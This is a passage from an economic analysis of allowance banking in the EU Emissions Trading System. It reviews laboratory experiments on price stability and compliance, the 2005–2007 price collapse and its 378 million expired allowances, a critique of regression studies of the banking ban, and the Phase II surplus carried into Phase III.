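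The game covered the years 2005 to 2013 and took three afternoons to play. Each company first worked out its emissions and how it could reduce them. It then bought and sold allowances on an internet platform, where the players' trades set the price. The organisers ran two versions, which differed mainly in whether companies received their allowances free, based on past emissions, or partly through an auction. A control group of students played both versions with the companies' data.

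Schleich and colleagues used the game to study what happens when the first cap is lenient and companies cannot carry unused allowances into the second period. According to Alberola and Chevallier, the price stayed low in 2005–2007 and companies invested too little in reducing emissions. The cap then tightened, the price peaked, and companies invested too much in 2008 and 2009.

Schleich and colleagues found losses beyond those caused by the lack of flexibility over time. In *The role of auctions and forward markets in the EU ETS*, Ehrhart, Hoppe and colleagues (2005) attribute these further losses to players not choosing the cheapest measures available within each period.

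An invented example shows the two losses separately. Three companies can each install one measure that avoids 10 tonnes per period. Measure A costs 100 euros per period, B costs 200 and C costs 450. The companies have exactly enough allowances in the first period and are 20 tonnes short in the second.

| Rule and behaviour | Measures in period 1 | Measures in period 2 | Total cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
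| Banking, cheapest plan | A | A | 200 |
| Ban, cheapest plan | None | A and B | 300 |
| Ban, too much investment after a price peak | None | A, B and C | 750 |

The missing flexibility costs 100 euros. The other 450 euros come from a mistake that the ban makes more likely but not inevitable. Because of the ban, the first-period price does not reflect the later shortage, so companies cannot use it to judge what a reduction will be worth. If nobody has prepared when the second period opens, the price may jump to 50 euros a tonne. All three measures look profitable at that price, and if each company decides alone, all three may go ahead although two would be enough.

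Forward markets could prevent this mistake. If companies could trade second-period allowances during the first period, the owner of C would see a price well below 45 euros and would not invest. An auction can also help, because it produces a price even when companies with free allowances are slow to trade. *The role of auctions and forward markets in the EU*, a 2004 working paper by Ehrhart and colleagues, reports that simulations with partial auctioning and forward markets were consistent with more reliable prices and lower costs. It attributes this result to additional simulations, not to the original game alone.

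Phase II futures already traded during Phase I, so a game without forward trading probably understates how much companies could know about the second period.

A more serious weakness is that the game did not compare a ban on banking with free banking under otherwise equal conditions, because its two main versions differed in how companies received allowances. The players were also still learning in the early years. According to CORDIS, they traded more often and took more risks as the game went on, and the companies were reluctant to use trading to cut their costs. Low trading and low investment in 2005–2007 could therefore reflect inexperience as well as the ban.

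The students did better than the companies under the same conditions, so part of the companies' loss must have come from how they played. The loss is still relevant because real companies would also be new to the market in 2005, but it might shrink as they gained experience.

### Random emissions and price swings

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *Emissions variability in tradable permit markets with imperfect enforcement and banking*, directly compared letting permits carry over with letting them expire. They ran 16 sessions with eight students each at Purdue University in the United States. Students could save unused permits for the next round in half of the sessions, while unused permits expired in the other half. All the students had practised beforehand. They saw no mention of pollution, and the permits were called "coupons".

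In every round, each student had to cover ten units, either with permits or by paying to abate. The eight students received 32 permits in total, so they had to abate the other 48 units. The researchers assigned them different abatement costs and different numbers of permits, which gave them a reason to trade. The supply of permits equalled demand at a price of 88 to 91 experimental dollars.

A round began with three minutes of trading, after which each student chose how much to abate. The amount actually abated then varied randomly by up to two units in either direction. A student who planned to abate six units might abate only four and need two more permits. The students then had two more minutes to trade before reporting their emissions.

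In half of the sessions, each student's luck was independent of the others'. In the other half, the students in any given round either all had good or neutral luck or all had bad or neutral luck, much as a cold winter affects every power station in a region. The table shows how far the average price moved, in experimental dollars, between the first and second trading stages. Each range covers the four sessions in that group.

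| Type of luck | Banking: average | Banking: range | Expiry: average | Expiry: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.18 | 4.08–8.71 | 17.56 | 7.63–25.24 |
| Shared | 10.50 | 5.85–12.74 | 27.63 | 20.15–33.75 |

Banking reduced the average price swing by 65 per cent when luck was independent and by 62 per cent when it was shared. Only one of the eight expiry sessions had a smaller average swing than any banking session. The researchers varied the rule while the range of costs stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that banking itself made prices more stable.

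Prices behaved much as the theory of expiry predicts. Students who had spare permits after good luck sold them cheaply before they became worthless. The price rose sharply after bad luck because nobody had saved any permits. Each additional unit of market-wide bad luck raised the late price by about 3 experimental dollars under expiry but by only 0.6 under banking.

Each saved permit carried into a round also reduced the late price by 0.94 experimental dollars. The cost curve implies that the average fall would have been 1.70 if students had used every saved permit immediately. The smaller effect suggests that they kept some for later rounds.

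Cason and Gangadharan cite experiments by Godby and colleagues in 1997 and by Mestelman and colleagues in 1999 in which banking also smoothed prices. Godby and colleagues used smaller random changes, of at most one unit. Alberola and Chevallier note that Godby and colleagues later found that banking and borrowing also increased the number of permits traded.

In *Cost Uncertainty in Experimental Emissions Markets and Price Control* (Mihut, 2016), participants could borrow allowances as well as bank them, and the random changes affected production costs instead of emissions. Prices became less volatile and differed less from one another, and the market became more liquid, meaning participants could trade more easily.

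### Saving for a cut in the number of permits

A known future cut in allowances gives people a reason to bank more of them than random changes do, as in Schennach's model of the American sulphur market. Cronshaw and Brown Kruse tested this in 1999 with a laboratory version of that market. According to Cason and Gangadharan, the participants achieved about two thirds of the cost savings possible from banking alone. When they could also trade, they achieved between 39 and 78 per cent of the additional savings that trading made possible.

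People therefore saved in the right direction but fell well short of the best plan. This is a reason not to treat theoretical savings as a forecast, although banking could still be better than expiry even if it achieved much less than its potential.

A known cut is easier to plan for than a political decision. Cason and Gangadharan also describe a 2000 experiment by Ben-David and colleagues, in which participants did not know when the number of permits would fall or did not know by how much. Neither kind of uncertainty affected prices or the volume of trade. This would fit the theory if the expected cut stayed the same. In the earlier two-period example, an even chance of a 5-tonne cut gives the same first-period price as a certain cut of 2.5 tonnes.

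In a laboratory, however, the experimenter decides which changes are possible. The students in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment knew that they would play at least eight rounds, and that a die roll after the eighth would end the session with a probability of one in six. They therefore knew the chance that a permit saved at that point would never be usable. Someone holding an EU allowance doesn't know the chance that the law will change, and may have to predict what future governments will do.

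Each session also took only about two hours, including the instructions, and had 11 to 17 rounds, so students could see within minutes whether saving had paid off. The experiment therefore can't show whether a company would hold allowances for ten years, or whether its managers would ignore a cap that tightens after they have left.

The experiment also cannot show what a dominant holder would do, because no student received more than 6 of the 32 permits in a round and every student traded in an open market designed to be competitive. A company that held most of the banked permits might withhold them to raise the price or to keep them from rivals. Banking could then make prices less stable, because the company could keep its stock from one year to the next.

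### The temptation to under-report

Banking also had a drawback in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment. Students reported their own emissions, and everyone started in a group with a 30 per cent chance of having their report inspected and a fine of 60 experimental dollars per unit of violation. A student who paid a fine moved to a stricter group, where the chance was 50 per cent and the fine 150. The student had to pass an inspection to leave that group.

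Students were 11 percentage points less likely to comply in sessions with banking. Average emissions exceeded the 32 permits per round in all eight of these sessions, but in only four of the eight sessions where permits expired. With banking, students could legally emit more than 32 units in a round by using permits saved earlier. But they all started without savings, so a session average above 32 means that some emissions were not covered by permits.

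Some of the difference in total emissions between the two rules may come from wasted permits rather than cheating. Under expiry, a student who has good luck late in the round may lose some permits unused, which lowers emissions even if everybody is honest. The lower compliance rate is better evidence that banking encouraged violations.

Suppose a student in the lenient group has just enough permits but reports one unit less than the true figure. If no inspector comes, the student keeps one permit for the next round. At a permit price of 80 experimental dollars, a 70 per cent chance of keeping it is worth 56 experimental dollars. The expected fine is 18, but a student who is fined also moves to the stricter group.

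Cason and Gangadharan still found the result puzzling, because expiry doesn't remove this incentive. A student planning to under-report could sell a permit during the second trading stage and make the false report afterwards. Innes had earlier used a theoretical model to predict that banking would reduce violations. Perhaps the students found it more natural to keep a permit than to sell one they were about to need. Cason and Gangadharan concluded only that the students saw a greater benefit in under-reporting when they could save permits.

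One suggestion was to test a rule under which anyone holding a large stock of saved permits needs two of them to cover one unit. In the example, this would halve the expected gain from a false report to 28, which is still more than the expected fine. It would also make honest saving less worthwhile.

Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2011), in *An experimental analysis of compliance in dynamic emissions markets*, distinguish between two kinds of violations, holding too few permits and reporting too few emissions. Cason and Gangadharan had punished both with the same fine and had not separated them in their analysis.

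For a company that holds enough permits, the only reason to under-report is to save more of them. It reports honestly if:

q × F > (1 − q) × P

Here q is the probability of an inspection, F is the fine for each unit left out of the report, and P is next year's expected permit price, discounted to today. If P is 20 euros and the chance of inspection is 40 per cent, the fine must exceed 30 euros per unit. If the chance falls to 20 per cent, the fine must exceed 80 euros.

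A company that holds too few permits has a second reason to lie, because an honest report would reveal the shortage. If S is the fine for each missing permit, it reports honestly only if:

q × F > (1 − q) × (P + S)

A higher fine for missing permits therefore makes lying more attractive. With the same price and a 40 per cent chance of inspection, the reporting fine must exceed 37.50 euros to deter lying when the shortage fine is 5 euros. It must exceed 180 euros when the shortage fine is 100 euros, the EU's level from 2008.

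The shortage fine can be low because the authority also deducts the missing permits from the company's next allocation, so a company that is short today only postpones the purchase. If a permit costs 20 euros today and next year's price, discounted to today, is 19 euros, the company gains 1 euro per permit by waiting, and a fine of more than 1 euro per permit is enough to stop it. In the final year of a system, the fine has to exceed the full permit price because there is no later allocation to deduct from.

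Stranlund and colleagues tested this reasoning in laboratory markets where the supply of permits fell halfway through each session. They compared three sets of rules:

| Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|
| Violations impossible | Baseline for comparison |
| Some inspections, a modest reporting fine, and a shortage fine of about a quarter of the expected price | High compliance with both requirements |
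| The same fines, half the chance of inspection | Many false reports, but few missing permits |

Under the weakest enforcement, emissions rose and permit prices fell, but participants kept saving permits for the second half of the session. Cheating loosened the cap, yet participants still had a reason to bank permits. A regulator who looked only at permit accounts would therefore have seen participants saving sensibly and almost everyone complying.

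All three sets of rules allowed banking, so this experiment doesn't measure whether banking makes cheating worse. But its theory helps explain why compliance was poor in Cason and Gangadharan's banking sessions. At a price of 80 experimental dollars, and ignoring discounting and the threat of being moved to the stricter group, the theory predicts that a student in the lenient group would report honestly only if the fine exceeded about 187, but the actual fine was 60. In the stricter group, a fine above 80 would have been enough, and the actual fine was 150. Students in that group were 28 percentage points more likely to comply.

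The EU's verifiers give companies less opportunity to hide emissions than the students had. Some member states can also imprison people for false reports, whereas the lower fine cost a student about 20 US cents. The laboratory evidence on cheating is therefore a weak objection to banking where measurement is reliable, but a much stronger one where the authority can check only some participants' use.

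## The market record of 2005–2007, when allowances expired

In Phase I, more than 10,000 installations traded allowances that were due to expire, with far more at stake than students in a laboratory. The price ended close to zero, as theory predicts for a market with spare allowances. But there was no parallel market in which the same companies could bank allowances, so economists have had to use prices, registry accounts and the dates of announcements to infer how much of the fall the ban on banking caused.

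### From 30 euros to a few cents

A Phase I allowance cost about 8 euros in January 2005. The price rose to about 30 euros in July 2005, then was between 20 and 25 euros for the next six months, according to Chevallier's doctoral thesis, *The European carbon market (2005-2007)* (2008). By late April 2006 it was back at 30 euros. On 21 April, the trade newsletter *Carbon Market Europe* led with an article headlined "CO2 Price Still Too Low" (Ellerman and Trotignon, *Cross Border Trading and Borrowing in the EU ETS*, 2009).

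The price collapsed the following week, when governments began to publish the first verified emissions figures. According to TerraDaily's *After A Soaring Takeoff The Kyoto Carbon Market Slams Into Turbulence* (2006), France, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Estonia and the Belgian region of Wallonia reported emissions below their allocations. Spain exceeded its allocation, but by less than expected.

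| Date in 2006 | Price of a Phase I allowance (euros) |
|---|---|
| Monday 24 April | 30 |
| Wednesday 26 April | 23.40 |
| Thursday 27 April | 16.50 |
| Friday 28 April | 13.19 |
| Tuesday 2 May | 11.50 |
| About 12 May | 9.25 |

The April prices come from TerraDaily, and the 2 May price comes from IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). According to the environmental organisation Bellona, the last fall followed reports that German industry had also emitted far less than its allocation.

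The price then recovered and stayed between 15 and 20 euros until October 2006, when it began to slide towards zero. Unusually warm weather in January and February 2007 reduced the need for heating, and Chevallier finds that it lowered the price slightly. The price also fell because governments reported in April 2007 that emissions for 2006 had again been lower than that year's allocation, and because each passing month left less time for a cold winter or a busy year in industry to use up the surplus. Ifri, a French research institute, records a price below 1 euro and then below 20 cents in 2007.

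Ellerman and Trotignon average the allowance price over the months before each surrender deadline. The average was 20.18 euros up to April 2006, 9.57 euros over the following year and 0.14 euros over the final year.

### Two prices for one tonne

At the end of 2007, a company could cover a tonne of emissions for a few cents. A tonne emitted in January 2008 required a Phase II allowance, which was trading at up to 25 euros for delivery in December 2008. Each allowance gave the right to emit one tonne, and a tonne did the same harm in either year.

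When holders can bank allowances, the spot price (the price for delivery now) stays close to the futures price less interest. If the spot price were 10 cents and the one-year futures price were 20 euros, traders could buy allowances now, sell futures, and deliver the allowances a year later for an almost certain profit. Their purchases would close the gap.

The ban made this trade impossible, because a Phase I allowance could not settle a contract for a Phase II one. *Modeling CO2 emission allowance prices and derivatives* (Daskalakis, Psychoyios and Markellos, 2009) studied the three main exchanges and also concluded that the ban significantly affected futures pricing.

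The April 2006 emissions reports sharply reduced both the spot price and the December 2008 futures price, as Alberola and Chevallier show. Traders probably inferred from the lower 2005 emissions that the Phase II limit would also be easier to meet. The two prices moved apart from October 2006. On 23 October the Environment Commissioner, Stavros Dimas, said that the first 17 national plans for Phase II proposed limits about 15 per cent above those countries' actual 2005 emissions, and that the Commission would be tough in its reviews.

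Chevallier's statistical tests show a second break in the Phase I price on 26 October, which he attributes to the prospect of stricter Phase II plans. That prospect explains why 2008 allowances rose in price, but not why Phase I allowances fell. A higher Phase II price made a Phase I shortage more expensive, so if anything it should have raised the Phase I price slightly. The fall must have come mainly from a declining risk of shortage, or from fading hopes that some state would still allow banking.

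### The 378 million leftover allowances

Ellerman and Trotignon counted the unused allowances using the EU's central registry, which lists each installation's allocation, its emissions, and the country of origin of every allowance it surrendered. The data were spread across more than 10,000 accounts, so a French research group wrote a program to collect them.

| Phase I allowances, 2005–2007 | Millions |
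|---|---|
| Surrendered in the country that issued them | 5,791 |
| Surrendered in another country | 354 |
| Total surrendered | 6,145 |
| Presumed issued but never surrendered | 378 |
| Total authorised | 6,523 |

The surplus was thus 5.8 per cent of the total. Calculating it from the installations' published allocations gives only 158 million allowances, because some installations had 808 million more than their emissions required and the others were 650 million short. The other 220 million in the surplus were allowances that governments had first held back, mostly for new factories and extensions and, in four countries, partly for auction. The public accounts did not include them in any installation's initial allocation.

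The larger figure correctly measures the surplus against the cap, but it is an upper limit on what holders lost. Ellerman and Trotignon presume that governments issued everything in their reserves, and they include about 70 million allowances that Germany took back from installations with far more than they needed. The Commission had objected to such retroactive corrections, but Germany won the case in November 2007. Excluding those 70 million, about 308 million allowances expired in holders' accounts.

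Some of every country's allowances went unused, even in countries that were short overall. British emissions exceeded the number of British allowances by 10.4 per cent, but imports equalled 15.9 per cent of that number. The difference is about 37 million British allowances that nobody used, even though other British companies were buying from abroad.

Ellerman and Trotignon suggest several reasons why holders did not sell. A company short of allowances must find more before the deadline, but one with a surplus does not have to sell. Many companies that had saved allowances in 2005 and 2006 probably lost interest when the price collapsed. At the average price for the last year, Britain's 37 million leftover allowances were worth only about 5 million euros in total. Some small operators may never have considered trading. Neither of Malta's two installations took part in any cross-border transfer,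 and 38 installations elsewhere surrendered exactly what they had received even though they had emitted less.

Other holders had bought the allowances that expired. About 850,000 foreign allowances expired in Hungarian accounts, for example, and about 240,000 Hungarian ones expired abroad. More active selling would have changed who held the surplus at the end, but not its size. It might have lowered the price earlier, since surplus allowances held in accounts do not compete with those on sale. Poland, the largest net exporter, could hardly sell at first because its registry opened only in July 2006. It exported 44 million of its 53 million allowances for the 2007 compliance year, when they were almost worthless, and earned less than half as much as France did from 42 million.

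Buyers could wait more easily because they could borrow from the next year's allocation. The Clauscentrale, a Dutch power station unit, emitted 4.4 million tonnes in three years but received only 2.9 million allowances. It covered 2005 and 2006 entirely with Dutch allowances, and 2007 entirely with allowances from 14 other countries. Ellerman and Trotignon infer that it had used part of its 2007 allocation early and bought replacements after the price fell. They found 475 installations with a similar pattern, which together borrowed at least 53 million allowances. British companies spent an estimated 458 million euros on imports, but covering each year's shortage at once would have cost them at least 864 million. The ability to shift allowances between years within Phase I was therefore valuable, even though companies could not shift them between Phase I and Phase II.

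### Alberola and Chevallier's test

In their 2007 working paper, Alberola and Chevallier tried to measure the effect of the ban on daily prices. They used the spot price on the Powernext exchange from 1 July 2005 to 31 May 2007, and left out the two months after 20 April 2006 when they compared the periods before and after the break. Their equation has this form:

price change = a + b₁ × (interest rate × price) + b₂ × (extra return on shares × price) + b₃ × shortage ratio + b₄ × French announcement + b₅ × Polish announcement + other terms + error

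The interest rate is the three-month rate at which banks lend to each other in euros. The extra return is what a European share index earned above that rate, and is included to test whether investors wanted a premium for the risk of holding allowances. The shortage ratio is the Ellerman–Parsons measure of the chance that Phase I would end short of allowances. Each announcement variable equals one on days when that government and the Commission exchanged official communications about the Phase II plan, and zero otherwise. The other terms cover the previous day's price change and extreme movements. A fuller version adds oil and gas prices and temperatures.

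If the price follows Hotelling's rule, it rises at the interest rate, and b₁ should equal 1. The table gives the estimates without energy prices. An asterisk marks a result that would be unlikely if the true coefficient were zero.

| | Whole period | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of days | 492 | 208 | 241 |
| Interest term, b₁ | −0.003 | −0.001 | −0.190 |
| Range for b₁ from their formula | −0.03 to 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.51 to 0.13 |
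| Shortage ratio, b₃ | 0.091* | 0.039 | 0.134* |
| French announcements, b₄ | 0.022* | None made | 0.031* |
| Polish announcements, b₅ | Not significant | None made | Not significant |

None of the ranges includes 1, so Alberola and Chevallier reject Hotelling's rule. They conclude that Phase I prices did not properly reflect the cost of reducing emissions, and that the French decision to give up banking helps explain why prices were so low. Adding energy prices hardly changes the estimates for France and for the shortage ratio.

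### What the estimates can show about the ban

The price fell from 30 euros to less than 1 instead of rising at the interest rate, so the rejection of Hotelling's rule is no surprise. That rejection is little evidence about the ban's effect, because the rule describes the price that traders expect, and unexpected news can push the actual price far from it. Alberola and Chevallier also report that Helfand and colleagues rejected the rule in 2006 for the American sulphur market, where companies could bank freely, so the test cannot identify a ban on banking as the reason the rule failed.

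The benchmark of 1 is also doubtful. Under the rule, a price of 20 euros should rise by 0.2 cents a day when the daily interest rate is 0.01 per cent, which is the interest rate multiplied by the price. But Alberola and Chevallier measure the price change in logarithms, roughly as a percentage, so the predicted rise is 0.01 per cent, the interest rate alone. If they multiplied the interest rate by a price in euros, as their equation implies, the coefficient that fits the rule would be nearer to 1/20 than to 1.

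The French announcements came too late to have caused the April 2006 price collapse. France submitted its first Phase II plan on 28 September 2006, five months after the collapse, and withdrew it on 28 November. The Commission issued its decision on 26 March 2007. News about France could still have affected the price during the decline that began in October, because a single state that accepted everyone's unused allowances could have supported the price throughout the EU. But news about Poland should then have affected it too, since either country could have had this effect.

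The sign of the French coefficient is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. A coefficient of 0.031 means that the daily price change was about 3 percentage points higher on French announcement days than otherwise. If those announcements made a ban more likely, the price should have fallen on those days. But Alberola and Chevallier treat the positive sign as evidence that the ban helped to push the price towards zero. The variable combines a first plan, letters about it, its withdrawal and the final decision, and these events may have moved expectations in different directions. The price was also falling by an average of 1.7 per cent a day after the break, so it may just have fallen less than usual on announcement days.

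The numerator of the shortage ratio is the futures price of a Phase I allowance, which moves almost exactly with the spot price that the equation is supposed to explain. When the price fell from 18 euros to 15, it lost 17 per cent, whereas a fall from 20 cents to 10 is a loss of 50 per cent. Percentage losses can therefore grow as the price approaches zero, while the ratio shrinks along with the price. This pattern can produce a positive coefficient even if traders learn nothing from the ratio.

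### The later versions and other studies

Alberola and Chevallier make a broader claim in the abstract of the published 2009 article, where they attribute low prices to both the French and the Polish decisions. They add that the normal link between the spot price and Phase II futures broke down after the ban. Chevallier's thesis, completed between the two versions, includes a revision of the study that shows how the Polish result could have arisen.

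The thesis extends the data to 17 December 2007, replaces the shortage ratio with gaps between spot and futures prices, and uses separate variables for each plan's submission and the final decision. After the break, the French and Polish decisions have the same coefficient, 0.128, because the Commission decided on both plans on 26 March 2007. They therefore provide only one observation. The estimate is again positive, but it rests on whatever happened to the price that day. The submissions appear significant over the whole period but not after the break, although both took place after it.

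The estimate for Hotelling's rule is also unstable. For the period after the break, b₁ is −0.19 in the working paper and 0.53 in the thesis, which still rejects the rule. By late 2007 the price was so low that tiny changes produced enormous percentage returns. The largest daily rise in the thesis data is equivalent to a move from 3 cents to 5.

The finding about futures is more convincing. Before the break, the gaps between the spot price and the futures prices for December 2007 and December 2008 both help explain daily price changes. Afterwards, only the December 2007 gap does. The gaps are calculated from the spot price, so the exact coefficients deserve caution, but the split between the spot and December 2008 prices is visible without any regression. Such a split is expected when allowances lose their value before the later delivery date.

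*Banking and Borrowing in the EU ETS*, a companion paper, applies the Hotelling test and the shortage ratio to the same market and again concludes that the ban weakened the price signal. It uses much the same method, so it adds little independent support.

Alberola, Chevallier and Chèze (2008), in *The EU Emissions Trading Scheme*, found that industrial production, which the original equation omits, also affected Phase I prices. The thesis identifies the sectors as combustion, paper and iron. If output in one of these sectors changed around the date of an announcement, the equation's estimate of the announcement's effect could include the effect of that change in output.

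In a later doctoral thesis on the EU market, Viteva found that traders generally responded rationally to announcements about its rules. But they seemed unable to work out accurately what banking and borrowing implied for futures with different delivery dates. A small price movement on the day of an announcement about banking is therefore a poor measure of the rule's value.

### The surplus, the news and the ban

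Most states had already refused banking when the price stood at 30 euros in April 2006. The price could stay high despite the ban as long as traders thought allowances might run short, and it collapsed when the emissions reports changed that belief. If governments had published the reports a year later, the price would probably have stayed high for longer, but the surplus would still have driven it to zero by the end of the period.

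The price ended at zero only because there was a surplus and companies were also banned from carrying unused allowances into Phase II. A shortage would have pushed the price up towards the cost of not having enough allowances, and each leftover allowance would have been worth as much as a Phase II allowance if banking had been permitted.

If unused Phase I allowances could have been carried into Phase II, each would have been worth less than the 20 euros that Phase II allowances actually cost, because the leftovers would have added to the Phase II supply. Phase I had an average of 2,174 million allowances a year, or 10,870 million over five years, and the 378 million leftovers would be 3.5 per cent of that five-year total. If the Phase II cap was 10 per cent lower per year, the share would be 3.9 per cent. Without the allowances that Germany took back, it would be about 3 per cent.

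Leftover allowances equal to a few per cent of the cap can change the price a lot, because the price depends on how many tonnes companies have to avoid. In an invented example, the Phase II cap is 10,000 million tonnes, the price without leftovers is 20 euros, and the marginal cost rises in proportion to the tonnes avoided.

| Emissions without any reductions (million tonnes) | Reductions needed without leftovers | Reductions needed with 378 million leftovers | Price with leftovers (euros) |
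|---|---|---|---|
| 10,500 | 500 | 122 | 5 |
| 11,500 | 1,500 | 1,122 | 15 |

If banking had been allowed, the Phase I price in 2007 would therefore have been about 5 euros in the first case and 15 in the second, less a little interest. The actual average over the last year was 14 cents. On these assumptions, the surplus accounts for the drop from 20 euros to 5 or 15, and the ban on banking accounts for nearly all of the further drop to 14 cents.

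However, more than 378 million allowances would have been left over, because a price of 5 or 15 euros in 2007 would have given companies a reason to cut emissions that year and save more allowances. The extra allowances would have lowered the Phase II price further, but they would have come from real emission cuts rather than generous allocation.

Similar allowances with different expiry dates sold for very different prices, which is better evidence than the regressions that the ban had a large effect. The price difference does not show that the ban caused the April 2006 collapse, because the news would have lowered the price of bankable allowances too.

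### The case for letting the surplus expire

The same figures support the main defence of the ban. If 378 million unused allowances could have reduced the Phase II price from 20 euros to 15, or even to 5, then expiry protected the incentive to cut emissions during the years that counted towards the Kyoto targets. Governments had set the first caps without verified emissions data from the installations, and expiry kept their mistake from carrying over into Phase II.

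The European Commission designed Phase I as a "learning-by-doing" period, according to its press release, republished by the news service Mondo Visione as *EU emissions trading (2007)*. By that standard, worthless allowances in 2007 were acceptable in exchange for reliable emissions data and a stricter second cap. Ifri also argued that Phase I should be judged as a trial, and noted that almost nobody was calling to abolish the system despite its problems.

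The defence is weaker for leftover allowances that came from real reductions. Alberola and Chevallier write that companies reduced emissions early, while the price was high. Those that had invested to free up allowances and saved them for later lost them like everyone else. In the last year, companies also had almost no financial reason to cut emissions, even if avoiding a tonne would cost 1 euro that year and 20 euros the next.

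Governments could have let companies carry leftover allowances into Phase II without raising the Phase II total by issuing one fewer new allowance for each one carried over, as the Commission demanded of Poland. Leftover allowances would then have kept a value of about 20 euros each. But there were 378 million of them, so companies as a whole would have had to give up between 3.5 and 3.9 per cent of their ordinary Phase II allowances. At 20 euros each, that would have transferred about 7.6 billion euros to holders of the leftovers, including companies that had them only because they received too many allowances in 2005.

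## The market record since 2008, when allowances could be kept

Companies ended Phase II with more than four times as many unused allowances as they had left over from Phase I, but this time the allowances kept their value.

### The exchange of 2013

In its *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026), the European Commission counts 1,749,540,826 Phase II allowances that holders had neither surrendered nor cancelled. The authorities deleted them and simultaneously created an equal number of Phase III allowances, as Article 13 required.

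The surplus arose because the recession after the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions, and because companies surrendered about 1.1 billion international credits from projects outside the system instead of allowances.

Other counts from the time differ. According to edie's *EU ETS emissions fall 2% but surplus allowances approach 2 billion* (2013), Connie Hedegaard, then the EU's climate commissioner, put the surplus at "almost two billion" allowances at the start of Phase III. She may have included Phase III allowances that governments had auctioned early, which the Commission now counts separately. The research institute I4CE put the Phase II surplus at only 1,425 million in *The EU ETS as bellwether of a flawed European Internal Energy Market* (2013). Its figure may leave out allowances that governments sold instead of giving away, much as the public accounts for Phase I had left out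 220 million.

The Commission's calculation shows what has happened to the stock since then.

| 2013–2025 | Millions |
|---|---|
| Carried over from Phase II | 1,750 |
| Allocated free | 9,230 |
| Auctioned | 8,779 |
| Other allowances, mostly sold to fund low-carbon projects | 337 |
| International credits exchanged for allowances | 497 |
| Verified emissions | −19,569 |
| Cancelled voluntarily | −1 |
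| In circulation at the end of 2025 | 1,023 |

Without the 1,750 million allowances carried over from Phase II, supply over these thirteen years would have fallen about 726 million short of emissions. Companies have therefore used the equivalent of about two fifths of that surplus and still hold the rest.

The total rose in some years. The Commission was still reporting a growing surplus in May 2014. More recently, the total rose from about 1,112 million allowances at the end of 2023 to 1,148 million a year later, then fell by nearly 11 per cent in 2025. FXStreet's *EU carbon surplus rises 3% on RePowerEU supply* (2025) quotes a Commerzbank analyst who attributed the 2024 increase mainly to extra allowances that the EU sold to pay for its REPowerEU energy plan. The Commission also began to include aviation and shipping in the count in 2024.

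### The end of 2012 compared with the end of 2007

Both periods ended with more allowances than emissions required, and the surplus was much larger the second time.

| | End of Phase I | End of Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Unused allowances (millions) | 378 | 1,750 |
| Equivalent in emissions at the time | About 2 months | About 11 months |
| Price | 0.14 euros on average in the final year | Between 6 and 7 euros at the end of 2012 |
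| Could holders carry them over? | No | Yes |

The price then slipped further but did not collapse. In August 2013, after the exchange, it was just below 5 euros, according to I4CE's *Reduction in free allowances for phase 3 of the EU ETS* (2013). At 5 euros each, the carried-over allowances were worth about 8.7 billion euros, compared with about 53 million euros for the Phase I leftovers at their average price for the last year.

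Banking alone can explain why the price stayed positive instead of falling to nearly zero, as it had in 2007. Companies had far more allowances than they needed for Phase II, so the spare ones would have become nearly worthless if they had been about to expire.

The 5-euro price depended not only on banking but also on how scarce holders expected allowances to become under the Phase III cap, which fell every year.

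The number of allowances a ban would have removed from Phase III is harder to estimate. Companies that knew their allowances would expire could have surrendered those first and saved their international credits, which they could still exchange for allowances until 2020. Ellerman had expected this kind of substitution in Phase I, but it turned out to be too small to matter. Credits were plentiful in Phase II, and if companies had saved all 1.1 billion of them, a ban would have destroyed only about 650 million allowances. Much of the surplus would have reached Phase III anyway. Limits on the number and type of credits might have reduced the substitution, but a ban in 2012 would probably have been less effective than the one in 2007.

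### Who kept the allowances, and what return they needed

The Commission calculates its total by subtraction, so the figure doesn't show who owns the allowances. The reasons for holding them are clearer, and they matter because some holders accept a much lower return than others.

Power companies sell much of their electricity a year or more before they generate it. Suppose a company agrees in 2012 to deliver a megawatt-hour in 2014 for 45 euros. The coal will cost 30 euros, and burning it will emit 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide. With allowances at 5 euros a tonne, the company makes 10.50 euros. If the price rises to 20 euros before it buys the allowances, it loses 3 euros. Buying them in 2012 removes that risk, which is called hedging. A company that hedges doesn't need to expect the price to rise, and it may accept a return on the allowances no higher than its cost of borrowing.

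A company can also hedge by buying a futures contract, in which case someone else has to hold the allowance until delivery. A bank can buy an allowance for 5 euros, sell a one-year future at 5.20 euros and earn 4 per cent with almost no exposure to changes in the allowance price. Banks could not make this trade across the end of 2007, because allowances from the first trading period expired.

Industrial companies often received allowances for free. A steelworks that cut production in the recession could keep its spare allowances for years when output recovered or its free allocation shrank. Keeping them required no cash, although the company gave up the money it could have made by selling them. Kettner found in *The EU Emission Trading Scheme* that many sectors still received more allowances in 2013 than they needed to cover their emissions.

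How much of the bank hedging could absorb depends on how much electricity power stations sell in advance. Suppose, using invented figures, that they emit 1 billion tonnes a year and have already sold 80 per cent of next year's electricity, 40 per cent of the following year's and 10 per cent of the third year's. To hedge all these sales, they need 1.3 billion allowances, about three quarters of the bank at the end of 2012. If they sell only half as much in advance, they need 650 million, and others must hold the remaining 1.1 billion.

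Since 2019 the EU has adjusted auctions when the number of allowances in circulation is below 400 million or above 833 million. This range implies that lawmakers regard several hundred million unused allowances as a normal working stock. The bank at the start of Phase III exceeded the top of that range by more than 900 million. Power companies need fewer allowances for hedging as their emissions fall, so a stock that buyers were willing to hold in 2013 may be too large later.

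Once hedgers and industrial companies have as many allowances as they want, the rest must go to investors who are betting on a higher price. These investors demand a higher return because they can lose money if the economy weakens or the law changes. If everyone expects a price of 25 euros in ten years, these investors will buy only if today's price is far enough below 25 euros to give them that return.

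| Yearly return that the last holder requires | Price today (euros) |
|---|---|
| 4% | 16.90 |
| 8% | 11.60 |
| 12% | 8.00 |
| 15% | 6.20 |
| 17.5% | 5.00 |

A large bank of unused allowances can therefore lower the price in two ways. It adds to later supply, which reduces the expected future price, and it raises the return that the last holder needs to keep its allowances. The second effect can lower today's price even if the total number of allowances over the decade is unchanged.

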